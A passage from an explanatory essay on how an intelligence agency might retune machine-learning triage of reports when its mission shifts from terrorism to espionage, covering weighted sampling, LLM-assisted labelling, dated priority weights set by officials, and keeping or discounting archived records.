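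*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk of fraud, but give even the lowest-ranked claims a small chance of selection. Otherwise, insurers learn only about the kinds of fraud they already expect, and their models may never become accurate, however many claims they investigate.

Reading 500 randomly chosen reports a day, at five minutes each, would fill the working days of more than five analysts. It would also turn up fewer relevant reports. If 20 per cent of the next 500 reports in the queue are relevant, compared with 10 per cent of all reports, reading at random would yield 50 relevant reports a day instead of 100. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) states that purely random selection would detect very little fraud, but it also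 cites work in which random sampling was better at catching changes far from the cases a model usually asks people to check.

Analysts would also intrude on the privacy of people with no known link to spying or terrorism by reading messages about them. An intelligence agency would need legal authority to do this, as well as a statistical reason.

Random review works poorly for very rare threats. If one report in 10,000 concerned nuclear smuggling, a 5 per cent sample would find one about every 20 days. A weighted sample can find such cases more often by giving suspicious reports a higher chance of selection. Every report's chance is known and above zero, so staff can remove the distortion when they calculate base rates. They count a report with a 50 per cent chance of selection as two reports and one with a 1 per cent chance as 100.

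*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system has run daily for over a year and estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. Using a model's risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it six- to elevenfold.

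The scores can go out of date without biasing the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made them less accurate in a simulation, the margin of error grew by 27 per cent with moderate damage and 63 per cent with severe damage, but the bias stayed below 0.3 per cent of the true value. An agency could therefore use its old model to help choose the sample, as long as the model does not also supply the labels. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the margin of error, which at the most extreme setting was 2.9 times as wide as at the recommended one.

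Pinterest can afford to label tens of thousands of items a day because a language model does most of the labelling, which costs about 95 per cent less than using people. Experts compare the model's labels with their own. These checks matter most when violations are rare. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half the items it flags are harmless. An agency that used a language model to label its data would also need to check whether the labels reflected its analysts' old assumptions.

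Human labels can have the same weakness. In the counterterrorism years, analysts recognised only nine of the 20 espionage reports they opened. At that rate, they would correctly label about 16 of 35 espionage reports a day. Random review also can't reveal messages the agency never collected, so some of the collection effort must go to subjects and places the old mission ignored.

### Priority weights outside the model

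If the agency's values are all that has changed, it needs new priority weights instead of new data. It can keep them in a short, dated list outside the model. An entry might show that from 1 March an espionage find counts three times as much as a terrorism find, and include the name of the official who approved the change and the date of the next review.

Pinterest manages its measurements similarly. It keeps the definition of each measurement in a settings file and stores the versions of the policy, instructions and model with each day's results. Experts must review changes, and staff sometimes relabel old samples under a new policy so that the figures remain comparable. The system measures rule-breaking and doesn't rank threats, but the same record-keeping would suit a list of priorities. An agency that recorded the date of each change to its priority weights could rescore last month's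 unread reports on the day its mission changed and see which should move to the top.

Someone still has to choose the weight for each priority. A government's list may rank espionage above terrorism without specifying by how much, and a ratio of 1.1 can produce a very different queue from a ratio of 10. Engineers shouldn't choose the ratio themselves. They could ask the responsible official how many relevant terrorism reports the agency would be willing to miss to find one more on espionage, then show the official which real reports would move up or down the queue as a result.

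Changing the weights can't make up for poor probabilities. The model gave report C, from the new foreign service, the same probabilities as any report with no distinguishing evidence. With the new base rates and a terrorism weight of 1, the espionage weight would have to reach about 14 before report C overtook report A, the one about chemicals in a garage. At that weight, every other report with no distinguishing evidence would overtake report A too, and the queue would be nearly useless.

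### Keeping, discounting or retiring old records

Officials disagree about what to do with archived data. At the 2020 conference, Captain Kanaan doubted that old data was worth cleaning up, while Brian Drake of the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to keep an untouched "gold copy" of everything. Drake said his agency had kept such copies since the Second World War. Staff who clean data for one task may remove a detail that later proves useful. Some contractors deliver data, especially images, that they have already prepared and labelled, and in those cases Drake wanted the raw data too.

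The two positions are compatible, because an agency can keep the original file without training the next model on it. It should also keep the original labels, with their dates, beside any corrected ones, because it needs them to test how a model would have performed at the time.

In its 2026 review, the House Intelligence Committee gave another reason to keep old files. It wants the agencies to study when and why they were right, as well as when and why they failed. Reviewers would ask whether there was evidence against a theory at the time, and whether the same reports would have led to a different assessment if they had concerned another country. They would need the original reports to do this.

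Keeping everything creates problems beyond the cost of storage. The committee recounts that the government expanded the National Counterterrorism Center's power to obtain and keep data after the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood and an attempted airline bombing the same year. The committee considers the balance between security and Americans' privacy an open question. A complete archive can also supply a language model with outdated documents, so the gold copy should stay out of everyday searches.

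Engineers can keep old records but give them less weight in training. A common approach reduces the weight steadily with age. If it halves every five years, a ten-year-old report counts for a quarter as much as a new one, and a forty-year-old report for 1/256. This is simple, but age is a poor measure of relevance. A forty-year-old report on how Soviet officers recruited engineers may teach a model more about espionage than a ten-year-old report on militants, but it would get only 1/64 of the weight. The agency would be discounting its Cold War experience just as it returned to a similar problem. Heavy discounting also reduces the effective sample size.

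Engineers do better to keep or change old data according to what has changed since it was collected. Pictures of trucks can stay in the training data as long as trucks look the same. Reports that link a type of company to a network that has collapsed should lose their weight or get a new label. When it is unclear whether a set of old records still helps, engineers can train one model with the set and another without it, then compare the two on recent labelled reports. The random sample is a good source of such reports because the old model didn't select them.

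### Forgetting the old mission too quickly

An agency can also overcorrect. A neural network retrained only on new examples may lose much of what it learned from the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the invented agency retrained its model on espionage alone and deleted the terrorism files, it could not easily restore the lost knowledge when terrorism returned. Rescaled probabilities and external weights are safer in this respect because engineers can reverse them in minutes.

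People take longer to replace, which is partly why the House Intelligence Committee wants to re-examine the idea of a National Intelligence Reserve Corps. The 2004 reform law already lets the Director of National Intelligence establish and train a reserve of former employees to call on in emergencies. These former employees would know their subject and the agencies' methods.

The committee also expects such recruits to reduce groupthink and bias towards "longstanding analytic lines". They could if they disagree with the current staff, but former officers may bring back the assumptions of their own years in service. Their knowledge of places and people would also become outdated while they were away. The recommendation gives no size or budget for the corps, so it is hard to judge how much expertise the corps would preserve.

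The same review recommends that the National Counterterrorism Center keep its leading role and proper funding. This is a sensible precaution against over-correction, but if every old mission keeps its full funding, the agencies will again have several top priorities and too few people for the new one. The committee does not propose a minimum for each mission that is no longer a top priority.

Maintaining a model's minimum ability to handle terrorism reports can take fairly few resources. The agency can keep the last version from the counterterrorism years and a set of terrorism reports for testing each new version. It can also use the random sample of 500 reports that analysts read each day. With 3 per cent of reports now about terrorism, the sample would include about 15 of them, enough to show whether terrorists' methods were changing while most of the staff worked on spies.
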